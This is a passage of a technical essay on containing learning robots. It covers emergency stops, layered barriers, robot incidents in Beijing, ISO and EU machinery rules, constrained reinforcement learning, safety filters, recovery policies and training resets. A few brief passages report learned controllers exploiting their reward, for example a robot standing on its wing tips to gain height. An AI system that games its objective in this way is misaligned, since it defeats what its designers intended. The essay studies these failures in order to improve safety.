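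Speed limits reduce harm more than they prevent exits. Halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter but only doubles the average time a randomly bouncing robot takes to find a gap. In the nine-square-metre pen assumed earlier, that time rises from about five minutes to about ten. A limit on motor force can stop a robot from breaking through a fence, but not from driving through an open gate.

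Battery limits are even weaker. At 0.3 metres per second, a robot with two hours of charge can travel more than 2 kilometres. It also stops wherever the charge runs out, which in Promobot's account was a traffic lane. A time limit can be much tighter. Trials in Floreano and Mondada's experiment lasted 24 seconds, during which a Khepera at its top speed of 80 millimetres per second covers less than 2 metres. But the next controller started a few seconds later from wherever the robot was, so the time limit restricted the distance travelled in each trial but not the total.

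### Watchdogs and people

A watchdog timer counts down and shuts off the motors if the control program freezes and fails to reset it before it reaches zero. Because the timer detects only missed resets, it will not stop a robot whose program is working normally but driving it at full speed towards an open door.

The same method works for a radio link. The operator's unit sends a regular signal, and the robot stops if the next signal doesn't arrive within a set time. If that limit is half a second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre before it begins to brake. If the limit is much shorter, brief interference stops the robot repeatedly, and somebody will be tempted to lengthen the limit or switch the timer off.

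People can recognise problems that no one thought to program a sensor for, but they are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works as intended. The EU's Machinery Regulation, in the text published by the Council of the EU, tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. For machines that move around autonomously, it describes a remote supervisor who receives alerts rather than watching all the time. The supervisor may only stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not be able to operate if this supervisory function is switched off. Such a rule would have prohibited leaving a robot switched on and unattended, as happened with Gaak, although the Regulation requires the function only "where relevant".

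### Why a stop must be independent

Suppose an emergency stop button sends a radio message to the robot's main computer, where a program switches off the motors. In tests on a robot with no faults, the button works 999 times out of 1,000. But people press it when something has already gone wrong, and if the computer has frozen or the radio link is down, the button won't stop the motors.

In a better design, the operator's unit continuously sends a signal that allows the robot to move, and a relay outside the main computer powers the motors only while that signal arrives. The signal stops if the operator presses the button, the radio link fails or the unit's battery runs flat. The motors then lose power without any action by the main computer.

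The Regulation requires much the same of remote-controlled, self-propelled machines. They must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a set time. The law can also require vehicles to have an emergency brake with fully independent controls in case the main brake fails.

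The Regulation's rules on emergency stop buttons cover all of a machine's movements, such as those of an arm, except travel, which has separate rules. A stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the button, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The button must be a backup to other protections, not a substitute for them.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

A wheeled robot on level ground rolls to a halt when its motors lose power. A two-legged robot falls over. If it toppled like a rigid, uniform pole 1.7 metres tall, the top would reach the floor at

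√(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L the height. That is about 25 kilometres per hour. A robot whose knees and hips go limp would probably crumple and land more slowly, but one that weighs as much as a person could still badly hurt somebody standing next to it. It might also be carrying something or standing at the top of a staircase.

It is usually safer for the robot to crouch or sit down before its power is cut. This requires a working balance controller, so the stop depends on software that may have caused the emergency. One compromise is to let the robot try to sit and have an independent timer cut the power after two seconds, whether or not it has succeeded. The robot may still fall, but a faulty controller can move it for only two more seconds. Keeping people a body length away removes much of the remaining danger.

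The Regulation leaves room for such designs. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. Other provisions are harder for a two-legged robot to meet. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and machinery must be stable enough not to overturn or fall. The Regulation accepts that some objectives may not be achievable with the current state of the art, but the design must still come as close to them as possible.

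### How layers multiply and stop multiplying

Because every barrier fails sometimes, designers combine several. Suppose a robot in an exhibition is heading out of its arena. The arena wall fails to hold such a robot 1 time in 100, the attendant fails to catch it 1 time in 10, and the building's outer door fails to stop it 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that it gets outside is

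1/100 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Multiplying is attractive because so small a number is hard to measure directly. If a barrier holds in all n trials, the team can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

If a member of staff then moves the robot out of the arena and leaves it alone, the arena wall and the attendant no longer provide any protection. Only the outer door is left, so the chance of escape rises a thousandfold, to 1 in 100. If the door is open for visitors, no barrier remains. A temporary pen such as Gaak's paddock adds a layer back, but how much it helps depends on how strong it is.

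Such a decision raises the overall risk even if it is rare. If staff leave the robot out and alone on 1 day in 100, the average chance for a robot heading out is

(99/100 × 1/100,000) + (1/100 × 1/100) ≈ 1/9,100

This is eleven times the original figure, and the exceptional days account for about 91% of it. The individual failure rates are still correct for normal days, but it was wrong to treat the failures as independent, because a single decision could cause two of them. A power cut can likewise make a radio stop, a geofence and an electric door lock fail together. To judge how well its robot is contained, a team should therefore ask what happens on repair days and during moves, as well as how strong the wall is.

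### Two failures in Beijing

Humanoid robots failed to stop in two incidents at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. The conference opened on 19 August 2026 with more than 300 exhibitors, according to People's Daily Online's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026).

During a demonstration, one robot fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that several engineers tried to hold it down and seemed to struggle to switch it off. The best source for the event itself is a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest, cited in RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026). The cause is less certain. NDTV writes that the remote-control connection "reportedly failed" and reproduces a social media post that makes the same claim. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs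 wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) also relies on unnamed reports, and attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction rather than to the robot acting independently.

If the link did fail, the robot should have gone into a safe stop by itself. Perhaps it had no automatic stop for a lost link, or the stop command didn't reach the motors. The designers may also have kept the balance controller running after a lost link so that the robot would stay on its feet. That controller could then have kept driving the limbs in a position it wasn't built to handle. Or a fault in the robot's computer may have caused both the lost link and the thrashing. Telling these explanations apart would take a log from the robot, and none of this coverage cites one.

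Whatever the cause, the robot was already on the floor, so the usual objection to cutting the power no longer applied. An independent switch would have been safe to use if somebody could reach it. When a humanoid lands on its back, nobody can press a stop button mounted there, so a second button elsewhere or a separate wireless cut-off is worth having.

In the other incident, a humanoid on a running track picked up too much speed, failed to stop or turn, and hit a protective barrier. The only account found is Williams (2026), *Humanoid robot loses control during the race*, a very short article on a little-known website about a viral video. Williams writes that the robot exploded, but the article's description of the video mentions only a backward fall and sparks at waist height. Williams doesn't say whether anyone tried to stop the robot, which would be hard to tell from a video.

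Even a working emergency stop might not have been enough, because a robot running at 5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, needs 6 metres to stop. Cutting its power would send it tumbling forward at nearly full speed. The barrier on the track, which did not depend on a signal or the controller, seems to have stopped the robot. Neither incident is evidence of learned misbehaviour, because no account links the robot's behaviour to its training.

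### Safety standards for robots

The International Organization for Standardization revised the first part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the design of the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine because the finished installation also includes tools and fencing. It does not apply where the public has access, or to robots made before its publication. ISO 13482, originally written for personal care robots, covers uses outside industry.

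According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance actively. Industrial humanoids therefore had no international safety standard written for them.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft under review, so its requirements can still change. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they move on legs or wheels. A planned second part will cover installing these robots in particular workplaces. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt the first part as a European standard. A separate ISO project, listed as a working draft, covers industrial mobile robots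 that don't need active balancing.

The new standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It would not have covered a demonstration in front of visitors in Beijing, or the AGIBOT robots in their Shanghai shop. People's Daily Online describes one exhibitor's live video of robots working at a road junction and in a car dealership, which are also open to the public. The requirements for robots like these come mainly from ISO 13482 and the law.

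### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, is binding and covers machinery that companies sell or put into service in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026), a guide to the consolidated text.

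A clause in Annex III covers machines with some degree of autonomy and "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The control system must not cause such a machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This is close to a legal definition of containment, covering both what a machine does and where it goes. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, explicitly including during the learning phase.

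Depending on the risk assessment, the Regulation requires autonomous machines that travel to have an enclosed zone, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Detection devices can keep a robot from hitting people without confining it to an area, so a robot without an enclosed zone needs another way to stay within its movement space.

The Regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume. It is therefore uncertain how the clause applies to a controller that a company trains and then freezes before sale.

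According to Certifico's list of exclusions, the law does not cover machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. This would probably exempt an experiment like Floreano and Mondada's. A modern version of the Magna show would be harder to classify, because it would be a research project in a public attraction.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation may therefore be in force without them for up to about eighteen months. The movement-space clause is already in Annex III, so the delay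 doesn't affect it. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European rules on workplace safety, confirms that the existing safety requirements still apply in full, although no official AI standards under the Machinery Regulation are available yet.

### Robots that keep learning after sale

The Regulation requires fixed safety limits for learning machines and lets the rest of their behaviour change within those limits. This makes sense because a fence doesn't need retesting each time the robot inside it learns something, but the approach leaves several things untested.

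One possible gap in the legal requirements is behaviour that nobody foresaw. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from self-evolving behaviour only if, when the machine goes on sale, they are foreseeable as an intended part of how it will develop. Unintended solutions often surprise designers, so the assessment may leave them out. The movement-space clause does not mention foreseeability, but another general principle limits all such duties to conditions the manufacturer foresees and to foreseeable abnormal situations.

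The requirement for outside assessment is also narrow. The Regulation requires a stricter approval procedure, involving an independent body, for machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform a safety function, such as detecting people. If a learned controller only drives the robot and a conventional system stops it, this category doesn't cover the controller. The future rules on high-risk AI might change that, because the amended AI Act counts a component as safety-related if its failure would endanger people.

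The clause also requires a result without specifying how to test for it. A manufacturer could reasonably run a robot 300 times and, if it never left its space, claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100. At five minutes per run, that would take 25 hours of driving, so a robot that updates its controller every night would have a different controller before the test ended. The result would still apply to a physical fence as long as the robot stayed within the weight, speed and force tested. It would be much weaker evidence if the robot stayed inside because of its own habit of turning back.

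Records might at least help investigators afterwards. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions. Companies must keep this data for a year and a log of changes to safety software for five years. Neither requirement covers everything a learned controller does, and both records are required only for proving compliance to national authorities that request them. After an escape like Gaak's, an authority could find out much more than anyone did in 2002, but the public might still have to rely on the owner's account in the press.

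## Limits on exploration inside the learning algorithm

A fence doesn't stop a robot from trying to leave, and the fence could fail at each collision. Researchers have therefore also tried to limit what a robot attempts while it learns, either by changing the learning algorithm or by putting a check between the controller and the motors. These methods all depend on something people supply beforehand, such as a budget, a model of the robot, a boundary or a record of past failures.

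### Learning with a budget

Constrained learning spares the designer from guessing how large a penalty for leaving has to be. The designer keeps the cost of bad events separate from the reward and sets a limit on it. The learner then looks for the policy π that maximises

J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and d the budget. If an exit costs 1 and everything else costs 0, J_c is the probability that the robot leaves during a trial, and d = 0.01 allows one exit per 100 trials on average.

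A common way to solve this problem, which *SHAPO* (2026) states compactly, is to maximise a single quantity:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains, the algorithm adjusts this price according to the violations it observes. In the simplest version, with a step size η, the update is

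new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Suppose that leaving earns the robot 200 points, λ starts at 0 and η is 10. At first the robot leaves in every trial, so J_c = 1 and each update adds 9.9 to λ. After 21 updates λ is about 208, so the penalty for leaving exceeds the reward, and the designer never had to work out how large that reward was. But if the algorithm runs ten trials per update, the robot has left 210 times by then, which is as many exits as the budget allows in 21,000 trials.

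The robot may also start leaving again. Once it stays inside, J_c is 0 and each update lowers λ by 0.1, so after about 80 more updates the reward for leaving again exceeds the penalty. A smaller step size reduces these swings but makes the first run of exits longer.

### What a budget permits

A robot whose policy exactly meets a budget of one exit per 100 trials still leaves ten times in 1,000 trials on average. The chance that it never leaves in 1,000 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Because the budget limits an average, a robot could also meet it by staying inside from 99 starting positions and always driving out from the hundredth.

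Many versions discount later costs in the same way as later rewards, so a late exit can add very little to the total cost. With γ = 0.99, an exit at step 460 counts as 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or just under 0.01. A robot that left at that step in every trial would be within a budget of 0.01. At the Khepera's 300 milliseconds per step, it would leave after a little over two minutes.

The budget also applies only to the policy at the end of training. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) points out that multiplier methods may eventually reach the right policy but offer no guarantees about the policies they use during training. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of many constrained algorithms. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a physical robot can leave its allowed area while it is still training.

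A high reward can be a sign that a method is breaking its limits. *CAPSULE* (2026) compared methods on simulated robots and found that the multiplier method broke the limits more often than any other on a hopping task. It also collected more reward because it broke them.

### Checking each action

A safety filter applies to individual actions instead of averages. In each control cycle:

1. The controller proposes an action, such as driving forward at 0.3 metres per second.
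2. The filter uses a model of the robot to predict where the action would lead.
3. It checks that the predicted state is safe, and that the robot could still stay safe from there.
4. If both hold, the action goes to the motors unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it, usually with the closest action that passes.

The second part of the check is needed because a robot's failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car one metre from a wall and moving too fast to stop hasn't hit anything yet, but no later correction can prevent the collision.

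*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested two filters on a simulated car that had to stay inside a square wall. The first simulated the car's motion ahead of time and checked that it could still stop. Because a stationary car is safe, this filter could be proven safe, and the car never violated its limits. The second used a neural network's estimate of the danger. It made violations much rarer but did not guarantee that they would never happen. The first filter's proof is harder to extend to a two-legged robot, because it can fall over when it stops.

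### A control barrier function in one dimension

Control barrier functions are a widely used way to build filters. As *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) defines the safe region, it consists of all states where a chosen function h is zero or positive. The filter then limits how fast h may fall. In the simplest case h is the distance to the boundary, and the rule is

speed towards the boundary ≤ αh

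With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from 0.2 metres away. If the controller always asks for full speed towards the boundary, the distance shrinks as

h(t) = h₀e^(−αt)

so the robot halves its distance about every 1.4 seconds and never arrives. If the controller asks for 0.3 metres per second, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 0.6 metres away. The rule also leaves movement along the boundary alone, so the robot can follow a wall at full speed.

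The function h doesn't have to be a distance. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, includes an application to a walking robot that has to place its feet on stepping stones.

A real filter checks the robot at intervals, so its safety depends on the share of the remaining margin that the robot may use up before the next check. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes this share a setting between 0 and 1. Near 0 the filter intervenes early, and at 1 it lets the robot reach the boundary in one step. With α = 0.5 and the Khepera's 0.3-second cycle, the share is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. With α = 4 it would be 1.2, and the robot could cross the boundary between two checks. More frequent checks make this less likely. The filter in *ORN-CBF* (2025) ran 200 times a second on a physical ground robot, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres per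 second travels 2.5 millimetres between checks at that rate.

### Delay, braking and wrong models

The rule so far assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. In most machines the motors change the acceleration instead, so the speed changes gradually. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) shows that the simple condition then fails, because the command has no direct effect on how fast h is changing. The filter therefore has to account for braking.

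To stay within the speed limit as it approaches the boundary, the robot must slow down at a rate of α times its speed. With α = 0.5 and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, it must brake at only 0.25 metres per second squared. With α = 2, the rule allows 2 metres per second from 1 metre away and then requires braking at 4 metres per second squared. The robot in the earlier geofence example could brake at only half that rate and needed 1.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so the filter would have allowed a speed from which it could not stop in time.

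A filter for that robot should therefore also use the geofence's stopping formula to check that the stopping distance is no greater than h. For this robot, the rule with α = 0.5 is stricter than the formula over most of the last metre before the boundary, but the formula is stricter within about 11 centimetres of it, mainly because it allows for a position error of 10 centimetres.

Both rules fail if the model behind them is wrong. Suppose a sloping floor makes the robot move towards the boundary 0.05 metres per second faster than its motors command, while the filter's model has a level floor. If the controller keeps commanding full speed from 1 metre away, with α = 0.5, the robot crosses the boundary after about 4.8 seconds. The filter then commands it to reverse, but this offsets the slope only once the robot is close to 10 centimetres past the line. An overshoot of that size matters if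 the boundary is the edge of a table, though it may not if the boundary is a strip of tape.

In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot learning air hockey under looser limits learned faster and hit the puck harder and more accurately. But its quicker movements could cause small violations because the model was slightly inaccurate. It left out the motor torques and the low-level controller that carried out the commands.

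Even a robot with a perfect model can fail if its safety boundary is in the wrong place. If the stored map puts a ledge 30 centimetres too far away, the robot can drive over the real ledge without crossing the mapped boundary. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states the general condition that the region a filter certifies must exclude every state that counts as a failure. Someone has to check that the region meets this condition, because a mathematical proof that the robot stays inside it doesn't establish that the region is correct.

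### Recovery policies

This kind of filter needs a usable model and a known boundary, and a robot that works from camera images may have neither. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) had the robot learn to recognise danger and get away from it. They trained a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, which takes over when danger is near.

A third component, the safety critic, decides which of them acts. It estimates the probability that a proposed action will lead to a violation, discounting a violation n steps ahead by a factor of γⁿ. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. On the physical robot, γ was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. Since 0.55⁵ is 0.0503, a certain violation could trigger recovery at most five steps ahead. If the violation was only 50% likely, the limit was three steps.

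When the recovery policy took over, the program trained the task policy as if the action it had proposed had produced the result. Otherwise the task policy could have kept proposing the same dangerous action without learning its consequences. In a simulated test without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. It had to move the tip of an arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. To give the critic examples of violations, the team first recorded 6,000 steps in which they steered the arm from random positions towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of these steps contained violations. These deliberate collisions, made under controlled conditions, helped make the robot safer during learning.

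Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and a multiplier method, with three runs of each. They scored each method as (successes + 1) / (violations + 1). Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method on the robot, and 2 to 20 times as high in six simulated tasks. This score mixes safety with productivity. A robot with 62 successes and two violations scores 21, and so does one with 20 successes and no violations, but someone working with an expensive surgical arm might well prefer the second.

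Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. In most of the simulated tasks it was usually the recovery policy, which means the critic had raised the alarm but the robot couldn't get away, perhaps because the alarm came too late. In the obstacle task on a physical surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time, so the recovery policy was never in control when a violation happened. The researchers suggest that the alarm could summon a human where recovery is hard to learn. That could help in the simulated cases, but it would not have summoned anyone before the surgical robot's violations.

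### Recent tests on physical robots

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) gives a four-legged robot a backup controller that uses a physical model rather than a learned recovery policy. The backup takes over at an inner boundary, before the robot reaches its safety limits, leaving room for delays in computing, communication and the motors. The learner also trains on recordings of the backup's corrections, and uses them more the closer the robot is to its limits.

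Mao and colleagues compared this system with Phy-DRL, an earlier method trained in a simulator, both with its controller frozen and with learning continuing on the robot. They report that Phy-DRL could not keep the real robot safe, while their system always kept it safe. They switched the backup off in the first and twentieth episodes to test the learner alone. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, five minutes in total, the learner could run the robot safely without the backup. With the backup on, the robot also coped with kicks, side pushes and loads of about 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) dropped on its back.

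The evidence for the real robot consists of videos and plots of its body height and forward speed, without a count of violations. It tests whether the robot stayed upright and under control, not whether it stayed in an area. Even if none of the 20 episodes had a violation, that would show only that the failure rate was below about 15% per episode, by the 3/n rule.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 control decisions per second and started with a cautious policy from a simulator. Their method, SOOPER, keeps a running total of the penalties in each trial. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the penalties still to come if the car takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches a set limit, the cautious policy takes over.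 With a limit of 5 and a running total of 3, the car may take an action with an estimate of 1.5 but not one with an estimate of 2.5. The estimate is higher where the car has less experience, so the cautious policy takes over sooner there.

Over five repetitions, the trained car earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy and kept the cost within the budget throughout, though it may still have touched a tyre. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods, and SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks.

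*SafeDojo* (2026) gives a clearer failure rate. It tested a Franka robot arm on five tasks among obstacles, after training it in a learned simulation of the scene. The arm completed the task in 76% of attempts but did so safely in only 70%, so about 6% of attempts succeeded but involved an unsafe contact. The number of trials was small, and *SafeDojo* advises caution about the results.

| Study | Robot and task | Violations | Compared on the robot with | Assumed or supplied beforehand |
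|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Four-legged robot, running indoors | None, by their account, but no count | Phy-DRL, frozen and still learning | Safety limits, a physical model and a bound on its error |
| Wendl and colleagues | Race car, reaching a goal behind tyres | Cost within the budget; no count of collisions in the main text | Its own starting policy | A safe starting policy and a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty |
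| *SafeDojo* | Robot arm, handling objects among obstacles | Unsafe contact in about 6% of attempts that finished the task, as a share of all attempts | Other controllers, some with safety filters | A learned simulation for training |

Other projects move the risky part of learning off the robot. In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) first used a rough simulator to teach a two-armed mobile robot a set of basic movements, with rewards that discouraged dangerous ones. The physical robot then learned each task in under an hour by combining these movements. This narrows what the robot can try, but the safety of the movements depends on how accurately the simulator modelled the dangers.

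In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a filter while training a Unitree G1 humanoid, then ran the robot without it. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Without a filter, however, a robot relies on a trained habit, which can fade, as it did in Floreano and Keller's predator robots. Leaving the filter on would be safer if the humanoid keeps learning after training.

### What the learner must start with

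Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration is not a well-defined problem without prior knowledge, because if anything might happen after any action, nobody can certify a first action as safe. Their method considers many plausible models of how the robot moves and accepts a policy only if it meets the safety limit under each of them. As data rules out some models, the robot can try more policies. But the method needs at least one initial policy that is safe, with some margin, under every model that is plausible at the start.

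Floreano and Mondada's Khepera could not have met this requirement because its first controllers were random. The same guarantee would have required a cautious hand-written or simulated controller to fall back on. Letting the robot crash was simpler, since it weighed 70 grams and ran in a polystyrene corridor.

### The cost in learning speed

Limits can slow learning because the best policy may at first lie outside what the robot is allowed to try. Wendl and colleagues explain that the learner has to widen the permitted set by collecting data, including where it expects little reward. Safety filters can also worsen performance directly. In *SafeDojo*'s tests, some competing controllers became too cautious once filtered. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* studies filtered systems that stop in the wrong place or get stuck in loops, as might happen when the goal is behind an obstacle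 and the filter blocks every attempt to approach it.

Yang and colleagues report faster learning with a filter than without one, and Recovery RL generally reached good solutions sooner than the methods it was compared with. One reason is that violating a safety constraint often ends the trial. A robot that crashes after two seconds gets only two seconds of practice from that trial, and someone may then have to return it to its starting position.

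How much a filter hinders a robot therefore depends on where the robot works. A robot that sweeps the middle of a room will rarely trigger the filter, but one that has to pick things up near the edge will trigger it constantly. With α = 0.5, moving from 1 metre to 10 centimetres from the boundary takes at least 4.6 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds at a steady 0.5 metres per second.

### Limits that nobody specified

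A filter can enforce only the limits it is given. Wendl and colleagues write that separating cost from reward prevents a learner from exploiting the reward through harmful behaviour, but this is true only of harms that the cost includes. For example, a cost for overheating motors would not have stopped the Chalmers robot from standing on its wing tips to gain height.

The separation still helps, because "stay inside this rectangle" is much easier to write down than a complete description of good behaviour. But the rectangle has to be updated whenever the robot is used somewhere new. A filter with the coordinates of Gaak's arena would have been useless in the paddock unless somebody had entered the new boundary.

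Recovery RL learns the limits from examples, so nobody has to write them as a formula, but people still choose the examples and decide what counts as a violation. On the surgical robot, a violation was a collision, which a neural network detected from the arm's own readings and joint positions. If the arm had touched something too lightly to affect those readings, the learner would have had no violation to learn from.

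## What resets and interruptions teach the robot

While a robot is training, people pick it up after a fall, take over its controls when it gets stuck, and stop it when it heads towards danger. Each intervention changes the data the robot learns from, and this can change which behaviour scores best.

### Why trial and error needs resets

A reset returns the robot to a starting state between trials. Most reinforcement-learning methods assume one before every trial, because the learner has to attempt the same task many times from similar positions. A simulator can do this automatically, but on a real robot somebody usually has to do it by hand. Floreano and Mondada avoided manual resets with their closed-loop corridor and a few seconds of random driving between trials. A robot learning to walk forwards leaves its training area within a few trials, and one that falls over may not be able to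 get up.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) point out that learning stops while a robot waits for someone to reset it. They also found that leaving out the resets doesn't work, even where nothing can go wrong. In one such task, a simulated robot had to catch a ball in a cup. Once it had caught the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping it in the cup, so it never practised catching and failed when a test began with the ball below the cup.

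Whoever does the resets also decides where the robot starts. If that person always sets it down in the middle of the pen, facing the same way, the robot gets little practice near the edges.

### A robot that walks itself back

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, reduced the need for resets by teaching a robot several walking directions at once. The robot, a four-legged Minitaur 60 cm long and weighing about 7 kg, trained in an area measuring 5 by 2 metres. Before each trial, a hand-written program chose the direction that led towards the centre of the area. If the centre was behind it, the robot practised walking backwards.

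This works only if a half-trained policy already moves the robot roughly the right way. In practice, the robot moved at least a centimetre after 10 to 20 trials.

The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in about an hour and a half. Two of the three training runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner. An earlier system that could not choose between directions needed hundreds of interventions in one run. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats, and needed 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha and colleagues attributed the increase mainly to the smaller training areas.

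The training method limited how far the body could tilt, using a multiplier like the one in constrained learning. In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times during training with this limit and over 100 times without it. After a fall, the real robot used a hand-written routine to stand up, which took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole trial.

If the robot still came close to the edge and was heading outwards, the program ended the trial early. The robot could have learned the wrong lesson from these stops. Suppose it earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, so that walking on indefinitely is worth 100 points. If the learner treats the stop as the end of all reward, the last step before it is worth 1 point instead of 100. The Minitaur's policy received no information about its position, so it couldn't have learned to avoid the edge. It would more likely have learned that walking fast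 earns less reward, because fast walking gets to the edge sooner. Ha and colleagues therefore counted the reward the robot could have expected if it had gone on walking, but they did not do this for falls.

### Learning the way back

Leave No Trace trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting state. Before the robot carries out an action, the program estimates how well this reset policy would do afterwards. If a successful return earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the estimate is roughly the probability of getting back. With a threshold of 0.4, the program blocks an action that leaves a 30% chance of return and hands control to the reset policy. As the reset policy improves, the program allows the robot to go further. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the program triggers a manual reset.

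In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing the learning. In a task where an arm could push a puck out of its own reach, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half the manual resets. For every 100 manual resets in ordinary training, the puck task needed 36 when the robot was allowed one attempt before calling for help and about 14 when it was allowed four, although the reward also fell by up to a quarter.

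All of these results come from simulation. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. A first fall from a cliff does no damage in simulation, but it could wreck a physical robot. The method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a glass.

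The method also doesn't contain the robot. It prevents the robot from getting stranded, but a robot that could drive out through an open gate and back in again would pass the test.

### Recent work with few resets

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, tested how modern robot controllers cope when resets are rare. They used two vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both had already learned from recorded demonstrations. In simulation, the researchers trained them further on tasks such as putting an object on a plate, and varied how many tasks went by between resets:

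| Tasks between resets | OpenVLA, success rate | SpatialVLA, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 37% | 25% |
| 32 | 0% | 2% |

One cause was the arm's starting position. The original demonstrations typically began from a fixed pose, but without resets the arm started each task wherever it had finished the last one. Automatically moving the arm back to that pose raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with resets every four tasks and by 10 points with resets every 32.

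The other cause was that objects gradually spread out beyond the arm's reach, after which no attempt could succeed. Wu and colleagues added a check between tasks that reset the scene whenever this happened, and the success rate rose from 14% to 64%. A learned reset modelled on Leave No Trace did no better than resetting on a fixed schedule. Putting objects back was as hard to learn as the tasks themselves, and the robot could still knock things out of reach while practising it. The check also outperformed the other methods when each was limited to 1,000 resets, which suggests saving human help for situations the robot can't get out of.

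Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, ran into the same two problems with a low-cost physical arm. One policy moved a cube into a tray and another moved it back, so each task reset the other. In this loop, the first policy failed five times out of five until they had the arm return to its home pose between attempts. In 51 minutes of later tests, they compared two rules for calling a person. Under the first, the robot called only when the cube was out of reach, while under the second it also called after two failures in a row.

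The second rule led to about twice as many calls per success and saved no robot time. Placing attempts made right after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about as often as any others, so there was little reason to give up early. The comparison covered only five sessions. Both policies were frozen, so it measures the calls and robot time that practice requires, not what a robot learns from it.

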